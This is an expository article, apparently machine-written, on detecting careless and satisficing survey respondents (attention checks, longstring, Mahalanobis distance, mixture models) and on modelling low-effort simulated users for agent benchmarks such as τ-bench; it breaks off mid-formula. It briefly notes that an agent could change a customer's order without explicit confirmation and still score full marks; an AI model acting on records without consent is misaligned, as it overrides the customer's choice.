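# Careless and satisficing survey respondents as a model for uncooperative simulated users in AI agent benchmarks

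## What careless respondents and simulated users are

Careless responding means answering survey questions without reading them or paying attention to their content. Psychologists and pollsters have studied it for decades, because a small share of careless respondents can change what a study finds. They have developed many methods for detecting these respondents and estimating how common they are. User simulators are a newer subject. A user simulator is a program, usually a language model with written instructions, that plays the customer while developers test an AI agent (a system that carries out a task by using software tools and talking with a user). The simulated user is the character the program plays in one conversation, and it tends to be more cooperative than a real customer.

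Survey researchers have described in detail respondents who do not make an effort. Developers who want less cooperative simulated users could model them on these respondents. Whether this works depends on what survey researchers mean by carelessness and on what a simulated user does in a test.

### Rating scales and panels

Most research on careless responding concerns rating-scale questions, where respondents mark how far they agree with a statement, often on five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A questionnaire may contain dozens of these statements, several of them about the same attitude. Some are reverse-coded, or worded in the opposite direction, so a person with a settled view has to agree with one statement and disagree with its counterpart. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) used a typical scale with 1,112 Turkish university students.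 It has 36 statements about sustainable development, six of them reverse-coded, and an instruction to mark "Neutral" placed among them. That instruction is an attention check, a question used only to show whether the respondent is reading.

The survey format makes carelessness easy because respondents can answer with one tick, every option looks legitimate, and the tick doesn't show how much thought went into it.

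Where respondents come from also matters. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up to take surveys, usually for pay. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, by the Washington polling organisation Pew Research Center, lists banner ads and social media among the places where companies find them. For a probability panel, researchers recruit people by random selection from a known list. Pew draws households at random from national address databases and invites them by post. According to the news report *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), this makes large-scale fraud much harder because nobody can open several accounts or keep coming back for the money. People can do both in an opt-in panel, where the pay gives them a reason to finish as many surveys as possible and reading the questions slows them down.

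### Four steps, and how people skip them

A careless respondent leaves out some of what a careful one does to answer a question. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes answering as a four-step process in which the respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, forms a judgment from them, and reports that judgment by choosing an option.

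A careful respondent who reads the statement "My bank is easy to deal with when something goes wrong" notices the condition at the end, so she doesn't consider how pleasant the mobile app is. She recalls a blocked card that took ten minutes to sort out and a disputed payment that took six weeks. She decides that the disputed payment matters more and marks "disagree" on the scale.

Answering every question on a long questionnaire carefully takes a fair amount of work, and many people do less. Krosnick (1991) argued in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* that when the best possible answer would take substantial mental effort, some respondents give a merely satisfactory one. He called this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough, and distinguished two degrees of it.

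In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps but does some of them poorly. They may stop searching their memory early or recall only what comes easily. For example, a weak satisficer reads the statement about the bank, remembers that their last contact with it happened to go well, and marks "agree". The answer has some connection with their experience but summarizes it less well than an answer given with a little more thought.

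In strong satisficing, the respondent skips recall and judgment. He sees that the statement is about banks and, without considering his own bank, looks for an answer that will seem reasonable. He might choose "neutral", or "agree" because agreeing is polite and rarely needs defending. Krosnick listed habits that result from satisficing, including taking the first option that seems acceptable, agreeing with whatever a statement asserts, endorsing the status quo, saying "don't know", and giving a whole set of different objects the same rating. The pure form of this last habit is straightlining, which means choosing the same answer option for a long run of questions.

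Krosnick's theory also predicts that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise. A question is harder if, for example, it is awkwardly worded or asks about events long past. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic, and motivation depends on whether the person cares about the subject or believes that the survey serves a purpose. These factors interact, so a bored expert can still answer an easy question well, and a keen respondent may cut corners on a question that would take ten minutes to answer properly. *Satisficing*, an early report from the survey organisation NORC, makes the same point about data quality in general, which it says depends on how ability and motivation interact with the burden that a survey imposes.

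Careless responding lies at the far end of this range. *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) defines it as failing to read item content or give it enough attention, so that the data may not reflect respondents' true standing on whatever the survey measures. Some psychologists call it insufficient effort responding. Ertuna and colleagues treat it as extreme satisficing, in which the respondent gives up on thoughtful engagement altogether. The strong satisficer knew that the statement was about banks, whereas a careless respondent marks "agree" because the previous six answers were "agree" and the pointer is already in that column.

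Strong satisficers and careless respondents look the same in the data, and for many purposes the difference between them doesn't matter. It matters more to someone who wants to imitate them, because only the strong satisficer would react if a survey statement turned out to be about his criminal record.

Neither kind of behaviour has to last the whole survey. *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* describes satisficing that increases as people tire, and satisficing that is present from the start in people who are unmotivated or unrewarded. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much carelessness depends on the person. Ertuna and colleagues report the prevailing view that it is a state which depends on the survey, the respondent and the surroundings, but also evidence that conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability predict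 it with some consistency over time. These findings are compatible because some people become careless more easily than others, though most will if the questionnaire is long enough.

Careless answers can follow patterns, so carelessness is not the same as randomness. Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021), in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, call the older label "random responding" misleading because careless people also produce regular patterns, such as repeating 1-2-3-4-5, and because humans cannot produce truly random sequences. Careless answers can also lean in one direction. In the Turkish sample, the differences between respondents who failed the attention check and those who passed it were consistent with a tendency to agree regardless of content. A program that picks options at random would therefore imitate a careless person poorly.

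### People who spoil data for other reasons

Discussions of bad survey data include several other kinds of respondent who are easily confused with careless ones. Most differ from careless respondents in that their answers depend on the question's content. Someone who lies for a purpose, for example, has to read the question to choose a false answer that serves it.

People who lie for payment are the hardest to distinguish from careless respondents, because the same person may do both in one survey. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Pew Research Center, 2026) uses the term "bogus respondents" for people in opt-in samples who make no effort to answer truthfully and try to finish as fast as they can without being disqualified. They disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. Pew suggests this is because researchers especially want members of those groups, so claiming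 to belong to one may qualify a person for more paid surveys. Someone who does this reads the opening questions about age and background with some care, picks the profitable answer, and then rushes through the rest. Pew's category therefore only partly overlaps with careless responding, and its counts of bogus respondents can't be used as counts of careless ones.

Jokers and trolls read the question and choose the outrageous answer for fun. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll by The Economist and the polling company YouGov in which one in five young Americans appeared to believe that the Holocaust is a myth. The result made international news and was almost certainly wrong. Undark connects the error with the bogus respondents that Pew had described. Researchers can't tell from a single "yes" to such a question whether it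 came from a troll, a paid respondent who says yes to everything, or someone who had stopped reading.

Ertuna and colleagues distinguish careless responding, which comes from a lack of motivation to engage with the task at all, from social desirability, which leads people to deliberately choose the answer that makes them look better. Schroeders and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say careless responding may be intentional or unintentional, but they exclude answers meant to create a particular image of oneself, such as those of patients who exaggerate symptoms to obtain early retirement.

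Respondents who misunderstand a question are harder to classify. A person who reads every word and still gets the question wrong has made an effort, and on a strict definition is not careless. But Schroeders and colleagues name comprehension problems, along with superficial reading, as an obvious source of careless responding. They cite a well-known self-esteem questionnaire that mixes positively and negatively worded statements, which work better together as a single measure the better the respondents read. Weak readers misread the negative wording and contradict themselves, and people who are not reading contradict themselves too. It seems better to keep the two groups separate, even where they can't be told apart in the data, because plainer wording helps only the confused respondents.

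Finally, some responses come from bots, programs that fill in surveys without a person answering. Language models have increased concern about bots, but the evidence on how common they are is mixed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a human had probably not written, while around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company raised suspicion. Prolific, a company that sells access to survey takers, built the detection tool and paid for the study. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that recent warnings about AI contamination overstate the problem and conflate distinct risks. Unlike a careless human, a modern bot can process every word of every question without losing patience, so its answers may look more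 attentive than those of human respondents.

### How τ-bench tests an agent

For most of their history, tests of AI agents gave the agent one instruction with all the necessary information and then left it to work alone, with no user to talk to. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used alternative developed at the company Sierra, puts the agent in the position of a customer-service employee who has to find out what the customer wants, look things up, follow company rules, and make the right change in the company's records.

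Each test has four fixed parts: a database, tools the agent uses to read and change it, a written policy for the agent, and a user simulator. In the retail setting, the database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's 15 tools can alter records. Under the policy, for instance, customers can exchange an order only after delivery. In the original set-up, the simulator was the language model GPT-4, working from a short private instruction that describes who the customer is and what the customer wants. The agent and simulator communicate only by chat, so the agent never sees that instruction and the simulator never sees how the agent uses the database.

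In one retail task, the simulator's instruction is to play Mei Davis, and it includes a postcode to identify her. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she is to mention both requests together. If only one is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear the savings for both. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad, and very brief.

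The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei cannot do both. The agent has to find her order, notice the rule, and work out that she would get $54.04 back for returning the bottle or save $41.64 through the exchange. It then has to tell her both figures and ask which option she wants. Her instruction is to take the larger saving, so she chooses the return. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card, which updates the database. When the simulator has no more requests, it writes a stop marker and the conversation ends.

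A program then does the scoring, with no human or language model judging the conversation. It compares the final database with the one that the task's authors specified in advance, and it searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the reward is

r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the database matches exactly, and the second only if the agent's messages contain the required information. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the second figure scores zero, as does one that gives both figures and then exchanges the chair. The share of test conversations with a reward of 1 is the agent's success rate.

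Because a language model words its messages differently each time, an agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore added a reliability measure, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The benchmark then averages these estimates over tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75%, but pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

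The scoring is quick and objective, but it does not check whether the agent follows the retail policy's rule to obtain an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing anything. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue Mei's return without her confirmation and still earn full marks.

The benchmark also needs simulated customers with definite preferences, because comparing databases works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. The instructions were therefore rewritten until no ambiguity remained, and each retail task was run more than 40 times to find those that still went wrong. If an instruction did not name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might pick a different one each time, and an agent that made no mistakes would fail. The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench*, also gives the simulated user actions to perform, such as restarting a faulty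 phone under the agent's guidance, and restricts them to what the situation allows to keep them predictable.

### Where the two subjects meet

Suppose Mei answered as a strong satisficer does. The agent explains that she can have only one of the two changes, states the savings from each, and asks which she prefers. She replies "ok". The agent might ask again more simply, or it might take "ok" as consent to whichever option it mentioned last and change her order. In the benchmark, Mei's instruction describes her as very brief but also tells her how to decide, so the agent never faces this choice.

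The second Mei is a low-effort user, someone who wants the task done but reads little, answers briefly or vaguely, or approves without checking. Low-effort users are one kind of non-cooperative user, along with impatient, digressing and hostile ones. Simulators built before *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) largely ignored non-cooperative users. Low effort sometimes appears in existing tests by accident. In one retail conversation that Yao and colleagues reproduce, the agent proposes the wrong lamp and the simulated customer approves it without checking. Because the benchmark wasn't designed to make customers behave this way, it cannot measure how often agents would cope if customers did so regularly.

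There is some reason to expect that careless simulated users would change agents' success rates. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users the writing habits of real people, taken from their chats with a language model, and success rates on τ-bench fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. But the user profiles mostly describe how people write, and someone who writes in untidy fragments may still read every word, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users stop paying attention.

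A simulated user can also be too uncooperative. If Mei never reveals which saving she prefers, no agent can be sure of reaching the one ending that the benchmark accepts, and a low score would reflect her behavior more than the agent's ability. The questions are therefore whether a simulated user who answers as careless respondents do would reveal agent failures that don't appear with a cooperative one and, if so, whether benchmarks should test for them.

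## How inattentive survey respondents are detected

Developers who want to model a simulated user on careless respondents first need to know which respondents were careless. Few respondents volunteer this, so survey researchers infer it from test questions placed in the survey, response times, and odd patterns in the answers. A number computed from the times or the answers is called an index. Researchers turn an index into a pass-or-fail flag by choosing a cut-off, such as flagging everyone who averages less than two seconds per question.

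### Test questions

Attention checks have to be in the questionnaire from the start. The simplest is the instructed item, such as the instruction to mark "Neutral" in the Turkish students' questionnaire. It identifies people who aren't reading, unless they pass by luck. On a five-point scale, someone who clicks at random has a 1 in 5 chance of passing an instructed item, and a straightliner passes if the correct answer is the option they always pick. With three instructed items that have different correct answers, the random clicker's chance of passing them all falls to 1 in 125, and the straightliner fails at least two.

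A bogus item is a statement that almost nobody could sincerely agree with. *Cross-cultural adjustment to the United States* used three, which claimed that the respondent had never used a computer, occasionally ate cement, and could teleport. The researchers counted any degree of disagreement as attentive and every other answer as careless. With this scoring on a five-point scale, someone who clicks at random passes each item two times in five, and someone who disagrees with everything always passes.

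Attentive people can fail these checks too, because they sometimes have a sensible reason for an odd answer. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) used the computer item, "I have never brushed my teeth" and "I have been to every country in the world". They chose these three because participants in earlier research had found valid justifications for unusual answers to the other bogus items, but not to these.

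The instructional manipulation check hides an instruction in text that people tend to skip. In a well-known version, the respondent sees a row of large blue circles running from "very rarely" to "very frequently", and the text above contains an instruction to ignore the circles and click a small blue dot at the bottom of the screen. People who skip the text click a circle. But a person may skip a long introduction and still read each question properly, so failing this check is weaker evidence of carelessness than failing an instructed item.

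Researchers can also ask respondents at the end of a survey whether their answers are fit to use. This works better than one might expect, though a respondent who has stopped reading may answer "yes" by chance.

All of these checks lengthen the questionnaire and can confuse or annoy careful respondents. People can also avoid being caught by skimming for the checks. The remaining methods need no extra questions, and respondents can't see them.

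### Response time

Survey software usually records how long each page takes. The common index is the average time per question,

t = T / k,

where T is the total time and k the number of questions. The reasoning is that nobody can read a question and choose an answer in less than some minimum time, which researchers often set at two seconds.

The average time per question can hide a run of careless answers. If someone answers 40 questions carefully at six seconds each and then clicks through the last 20 at one second each, the average is 4.3 seconds, well above the cut-off, although a third of the answers are worthless. Timing each page separately would reveal the change. One long interruption can also raise the average enough to hide fast clicking elsewhere.

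Response time misses careless people who respond slowly, such as someone watching television between clicks. It can also wrongly flag attentive people who respond quickly. *Identifying low test-taking effort during low-stakes tests* points out that experts taking a knowledge test may spot the keywords in a question and decide within seconds whether they can answer it.

### Runs and spread

Once the answers are in, the easiest thing to look for is repetition. The longest run, which researchers call the longstring index, is the largest number of consecutive questions that a person answered with the same option:

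L = the largest m for which x_j = x_(j+1) = … = x_(j+m−1),

where x_j is the answer to question j. It identifies straightliners, provided that the questionnaire mixes topics or includes reverse-coded statements. Otherwise, a customer who is happy with her bank could honestly agree with ten favourable statements in a row.

The within-person standard deviation, also called intra-individual response variability, measures how far a person's answers spread around that person's own average:

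s = √[ Σ (x_j − x̄)² / (k − 1) ].

A straightliner scores zero on this index. Someone who gives ten 4s and ten 5s, in any order, scores only 0.51, so the index also detects people who alternate between neighbouring options. Its weakness, as Schroeders and colleagues note, is that both low and high values may indicate carelessness, because random clicking spreads answers widely.

The following made-up example has ten statements on a five-point scale, some of them reverse-coded.

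| Respondent | Answers | Longest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 4 4 2 5 2 3 4 1 4 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Straightliner | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Random clicker | 2 5 1 3 5 2 4 4 1 3 | 2 | 1.49 |

Both indices detect the straightliner but not the random clicker, whose longest run equals the attentive person's and whose standard deviation is almost the same. A cut-off low enough to flag the random clicker's standard deviation of 1.49 as too high would also flag many attentive people who hold firm views and use both ends of the scale.

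### Agreement between a person's own answers

To find random clickers, researchers check whether a person answers similar questions in similar ways. Suppose statements 1 and 6 in the example have nearly the same meaning, as do 2 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 10. The attentive person's paired answers are (4, 3), (4, 4), (2, 1), (5, 4) and (2, 1), which have a correlation of 0.96. The random clicker's paired answers have a correlation of 0.13.

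This is the psychometric synonym index. In a real survey, the researcher doesn't decide which statements match but looks for pairs whose answers correlate strongly across the whole sample, commonly above 0.60. If the pairs are (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on, the index for one person is

r_syn = corr(x_a, x_b), taken across the pairs.

The psychometric antonym index does the same with pairs that have a strong negative correlation, so a careful person should score well below zero. Both need at least three pairs, and preferably many more.

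Even-odd consistency, also called personal reliability, uses whole scales, meaning sets of statements that measure one attitude. The researcher reverses the scores of reverse-coded statements, splits each scale into its odd-numbered and even-numbered statements, and averages each half. With O_s and E_s as a person's two averages on scale s, the index is

r_eo = corr(O_s, E_s), taken across the scales.

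Someone who scores high on one half of a scale should score high on the other half. The result can depend on how the items happen to be split, so a newer version of this check averages the results over many random splits.

The straightliner in the table has no synonym score, because a correlation is undefined when the answers never vary. If the software treats a missing score as a pass, the most obvious careless respondent in the sample passes. Consistency indices can also fail on patterned answers. A person who repeats 1-2-3-4-5 down the page would give identical answers to statements 1 and 6, 2 and 7, and so on, and get a perfect synonym score of 1. Their longest run would be 1 and their standard deviation 1.49, so they would pass all three tests. Presenting the statements in a different random order to each respondent makes the pattern unlikely to line up with the synonym pairs.

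### Agreement with everybody else

Another approach compares a respondent with the rest of the sample. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole set of answers is, allowing for the way the questions usually go together:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m),

where x is the list of the person's answers, m the list of sample averages, and S the table of variances and covariances between questions. Take two questions whose answers correlate at 0.8. A person who is one standard deviation above average on both has a D² of 1.1. A person who is one above on the first and one below on the second has a D² of 10. Each answer is equally ordinary by itself, but the second combination is rare.

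Random clicking produces many rare combinations of answers, so this index detects it well. It can miss a straightliner who marks "neutral" throughout, because those answers lie close to the average on most questions. It also depends on most respondents being careful. If too many people click at random, their answers shape the averages and covariances, and careful respondents may look unusual.

Person-fit statistics come from educational testing, where somebody who solves the hard problems and fails the easy ones arouses suspicion. In an attitude survey, "easy" means popular. Most customers will agree that their bank keeps their money safe, and fewer that they would miss it if it closed. Agreeing with the second statement but not the first is a Guttman error. For yes-or-no statements, *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* gives the count as

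G = Σ X_h (1 − X_e),

summed over all pairs in which h is the less popular statement and e the more popular one, with X equal to 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the largest possible count gives a value between 0 and 1:

G_normed = G / [r (L − r)],

where L is here the number of statements and r the number the person agreed with. Someone who agrees with 4 of 10 statements could make at most 24 errors, so 6 errors give 0.25. For rating scales, researchers treat each step up the scale as a separate yes-or-no choice.

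A more elaborate statistic, l_z, starts from a statistical model that gives the probability of each answer for a person with a given attitude. The researcher adds up the logarithms of those probabilities for the answers the person actually gave and standardizes the sum:

l_z = (l − E[l]) / √Var[l], with l = Σ ln P(x_j | θ),

where θ is the person's estimated attitude. Large negative values mean that the answers are improbable for anyone with that attitude. A simpler relative, the person-total correlation, correlates one person's answers with the average answers of the sample.

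Respondents who answer carefully can still have poor person fit. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* gives the example of a patient with severe problems in one area of health, whose answers vary between areas because the patient's condition does. Every index that compares a person with the sample has this problem, because an unusual but attentive respondent may resemble a careless one.

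### How often a flag is right

Two numbers describe how well a flag works. Sensitivity is the share of careless respondents that it marks, and specificity is the share of careful respondents that it leaves alone. Neither gives the chance that a marked person is careless, which also depends on how common carelessness is in the sample:

P(careless | flagged) = sens × p / [sens × p + (1 − spec) × (1 − p)],

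where p is the share of careless respondents.

If 10% of a sample of 1,000 people are careless, a flag with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity marks 80 of the 100 careless people and 45 of the 900 careful ones, so 64% of the 125 people it marks are careless. If only 2% are careless, it marks 16 of the 20 careless people and 49 of the 980 careful ones, so only about 25% of the 65 people it marks are careless. In that case, a researcher who deletes everyone it marks loses about three careful respondents for each careless one removed.

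The share of respondents flagged is also a poor estimate of how common carelessness is. The flag marks 12.5% of one of these samples and 6.5% of the other, less than a twofold difference, although their rates of carelessness differ fivefold.

### Experiments with people told to be careless

Measuring sensitivity requires knowing who was careless, so Goldammer, Annen and colleagues (2020), in *Careless responding in questionnaire measures*, told people how to answer. They gave 359 Swiss conscripts a 100-item questionnaire, mostly about their platoon leader and their attitude to the army. One group was told to answer every item accurately. A second was told to choose any option, whether or not it applied to them, on half of the items in each scale. A third was told to give the opposite of their true answer on half of the items.

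The researchers compared the indices by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen careless person gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen careful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Even-odd consistency and the Mahalanobis distance both reached 0.94. The longest run scored 0.44 and the within-person standard deviation 0.35, and the researchers concluded that neither index was effective. The standard deviation's AUC was below 0.5 because the researchers treated a small spread as suspicious, but the people following instructions to answer carelessly had spread their answers more widely than the careful group.

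In the experiment, the two-second rule flagged nobody when applied to the whole questionnaire, because everyone had answered half of the items carefully. When applied to the pages with the special instructions, it flagged between 16% and 39% of the people in the two careless groups and at most 2% of the careful ones.

*Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous* (Denison and Wiernik, 2022) objected that the experiment could not support its verdict on the longest run and the standard deviation. People told to give the opposite of their true answer have to read the question first, so they are not careless. People told to pick any option will probably vary their choices. Both instructions therefore produce inconsistent answers but almost no long runs, which leaves little for an index of long runs to detect. Real respondents do produce long runs, and the paper cites a dataset in which 3.5%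 of participants chose the same option over and over. It suggested giving people a goal instead of a method, such as finishing as quickly as possible, perhaps while still appearing careful.

The objection holds for the first experiment. The original team and two more researchers then ran new experiments along these lines. In the 2024 studies, Goldammer and colleagues told some conscripts to act uninterested in a 60-item personality questionnaire and to finish quickly without being caught. In later studies, they told paid Prolific respondents to answer without effort and assured them there would be no penalty. The table shows the AUCs for people who were careless throughout, next to the 2020 AUCs for people who were careless on half of the items.

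| Index | 2020, conscripts | 2024, conscripts avoiding detection | 2024, Prolific, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd consistency | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Synonyms | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Antonyms | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Time per item | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Longest run | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The longest run and the standard deviation did better than before but remained the weakest of the seven. When all the statements in a scale were worded in the same direction, neither did better than chance. Goldammer and colleagues again advised against using either measure.

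That advice seems too strong. An AUC averages over all careless people, so an index that finds one type perfectly but misses the others gets a low AUC. If 5% of careless respondents straightline, and an index always ranks them as the most suspicious people in the sample but can't tell the other 95% from careful respondents, its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.53. That is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, but the index would still be worth computing. Data from people who were careless without being told to be also support keeping the longest run. In the Turkish sample of Ertuna and colleagues, students who failed the attention check had an average longest run of 15.2, against 9.3 for those who passed.

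The 2024 studies also tested attention checks. Three bogus items had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.83. A set of eight, tested in a different sample, had an AUC of 0.89 for people who were careless on the last third of the questionnaire and 0.98 for those careless throughout. The corresponding AUCs for eight instructed items were 0.75 and 0.84. Goldammer and colleagues therefore recommend at least eight bogus items, but acknowledge that this many could irritate people in a survey of fewer than 60 questions.

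Combining indices worked better than using the best one alone. Among conscripts who were careless on the last third, even-odd consistency found 53% at a threshold that flagged 5% of careful respondents, while all the effective indices together found 69%. In the Prolific study with bogus items, the combination found every careless respondent, but the researchers had fitted the weights to the same answers they classified, so it would probably find a smaller share in a new sample. They also calculated the Mahalanobis distance so that careful respondents set the norm, which is impossible in an ordinary survey unless researchers already know who was careful.

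All of these participants were trying to follow an instruction, even if it was to make no effort. Goldammer and colleagues accept that the behaviour may only partly resemble natural carelessness.

### Learning the usual pattern from the answers

The indices above test for particular signs of carelessness that researchers chose in advance. A program can instead learn how answers in a survey usually go together and flag respondents whose answers depart from that pattern. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on nine existing surveys, with between 308 and 14,765 respondents each. The study used attention-check results only to score the programs afterwards, not to train them.

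One method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each person's answers into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the answers from them. This works only when the answers follow common patterns, such as people who trust their bank also tending to recommend it. Random answers follow few such patterns, so the network rebuilds them badly, and a large error suggests carelessness.

An autoencoder that trains on everyone may eventually learn to rebuild the careless answers as well. To prevent this, Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis had the network learn only from the people it already rebuilt best. If ℓ₍₁₎ ≤ ℓ₍₂₎ ≤ … are the errors in a batch of N people, sorted from smallest to largest, the training minimizes

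(1/n) Σ ℓ₍ᵢ₎ for i = 1 to n, with n = ⌊qN/100⌋,

where q is the percentage of people kept. Keeping 85 to 90% raised the AUC by about 0.04 on average.

The other method, the Chow-Liu tree, links the questions in a branching structure in which each question except the first depends on one other. The algorithm chooses the links by mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another:

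I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) ln { p(a, b) / [p(a) p(b)] }.

The probability of a full set of answers is then

p(x) = p(x_root) × Π p(x_j | x_parent(j)),

and the people with the least probable answers are the suspects. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis illustrate this with a small invented survey of teenagers. A tall, heavy boy aged 15 to 17 in high school has a probability of 0.055. A short, heavy girl aged 12 to 14 who also reports being in high school has a probability of 0.0043, about thirteen times lower. The two unlikely links, between height and weight and between age and school, account for most of the difference.

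The tree performed most consistently, but results varied widely between surveys. Its AUC was 0.80 in a survey of political attitudes in California, where 975 of 2,725 people failed a check. It reached 0.88 in a personality survey, but that figure is very uncertain because only six people counted as inattentive. In a survey of paid online workers, it stayed between 0.57 and 0.61.

Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis attribute the variation mainly to how the questionnaires were built. The numbers of respondents and questions had no reliable relation to detection. Detection tended to be better when the autoencoders had a larger advantage in reconstructing answers over a program that always guesses the most common one. Across the nine surveys, this advantage had a correlation of 0.69 with the average AUC. The explanation is plausible because when several questions measure the same attitude, each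 answer helps predict the others, and a careless person gives many answers that don't fit those predictions. If every question concerns something different, the other answers can't be used to detect carelessness in this way. Even-odd consistency and the synonym index need overlapping questions for the same reason.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, which comes from only nine surveys and a correlation that barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.04). Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis also write that even linear models can reliably separate attentive from inattentive people in well-structured surveys. But in their own results, the linear autoencoder, their simplest model, had AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.63, while the tree did much better on several of the same surveys. A well-structured questionnaire seems necessary for good detection, but the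 choice of model still matters.

The scores also depend on which attention check is used to define inattention. One survey, about COVID-19 misinformation, gave 853 respondents four checks, which 636, 236, 68 and 172 of them failed. At least one check was failed by 686 people, but only 28 failed all four, so the share of inattentive respondents could be 80% or 3% depending on the definition. Another of the nine surveys had no attention checks, and its "inattentive" respondents were teenagers who gave outrageous answers on purpose rather than carelessly. The programs still detected them fairly well.

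### Cut-offs and the number of flags

Many of the cut-offs in use are rules of thumb, and one study may involve several. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* removed people who finished 63 items in under three minutes, or who had an even-odd consistency below 0.30, a Mahalanobis distance above the 95th percentile, or a standard deviation more than two standard deviations from the sample's mean. For the longest run of identical answers, it plotted the values and put the cut-off where the curve bent.

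A cut-off from one questionnaire may be badly wrong for another. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* reports one recommendation to treat respondents as careless if their longest run of identical answers exceeds 7. That cut-off would have flagged the average attentive student in the Turkish sample. A 5% cut-off calculated from the sample itself flags 5% of respondents whether everyone was careful or a third were careless.

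A safer method is to decide what share of careful respondents can be lost and set the cut-off to match. This requires a group known to be careful. Goldammer and colleagues had one in their 2020 experiment and used it to test the multiple-hurdle approach, in which a respondent has to pass every index to stay in the data. With each of five cut-offs set to lose 5% of careful respondents, the approach removed 96% of the careless respondents and 21% of the careful ones. With each set to lose 1%, it removed 75% and 4%. In a sample where 10% are careless, about a third of the respondents removed with the 5% cut-offs would be careless, compared with about two thirds with the 1% cut-offs.

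The losses add up because every index makes its own mistakes. If five independent flags each wrongly mark 5% of careful people, 23% will have at least one flag, but only about 2% will have two or more, which is why it makes sense to require several flags before removing anyone. *Predictors of sustainment of two distinct nutrition and physical activity programs*, a study of childcare centres, used a cautious form of this rule, examining a person's answers more closely only when at least two of four indices had flagged them.

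Requiring two flags instead of one helps most when carelessness is rare. In the sample where 2% of people are careless, a person marked by one flag with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has about a 25% chance of being careless. Requiring a second, independent flag with the same sensitivity and specificity raises that chance to 84% but lowers overall sensitivity from 80% to 64%.

Real flags are not independent, however. Curran (2016), in *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, notes that being caught by one technique can make a person less likely to be caught by another. A straightliner is flagged by the longest-run check but may pass the consistency checks, while a random clicker does the reverse. Requiring both flags would therefore miss the clearest cases of each type. The longest run and the standard deviation often flag the same person for the same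 reason, so using both adds little evidence. Curran recommends applying several techniques in turn, each to remove the cases it detects best. A researcher who prefers to require two flags needs to choose checks so that each type of careless respondent can trigger two different ones, such as a short response time together with either a long run or poor consistency.

The right cut-off also depends on what the flags are for. A pollster who wants clean data may accept losing some careful respondents. Someone collecting examples of carelessness for a simulated user to imitate has more reason to require strong evidence before flagging anyone, because careful respondents among the examples would make the simulated user too attentive. But a strict cut-off mostly finds blatant cases, and a simulated user based only on those would be more careless than the typical careless respondent. Mixture models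 avoid a sharp cut-off by estimating how likely each person is to be careless.

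## How careless answering is modelled statistically

Imitating careless respondents requires knowing how they answer as well as who they are. Statisticians usually describe careless answering with mixture models, which assume that a sample contains an attentive group and a careless group, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which.

### The two-group mixture

Suppose each respondent has a probability ε of being careless. A careless person's answers x come from a distribution g(x) that has nothing to do with the questions' content. An attentive person's answers come from a distribution f(x | θ), where θ stands for the quantities that describe how careful people answer. The likelihood, meaning the probability of all the observed answers under the model, is

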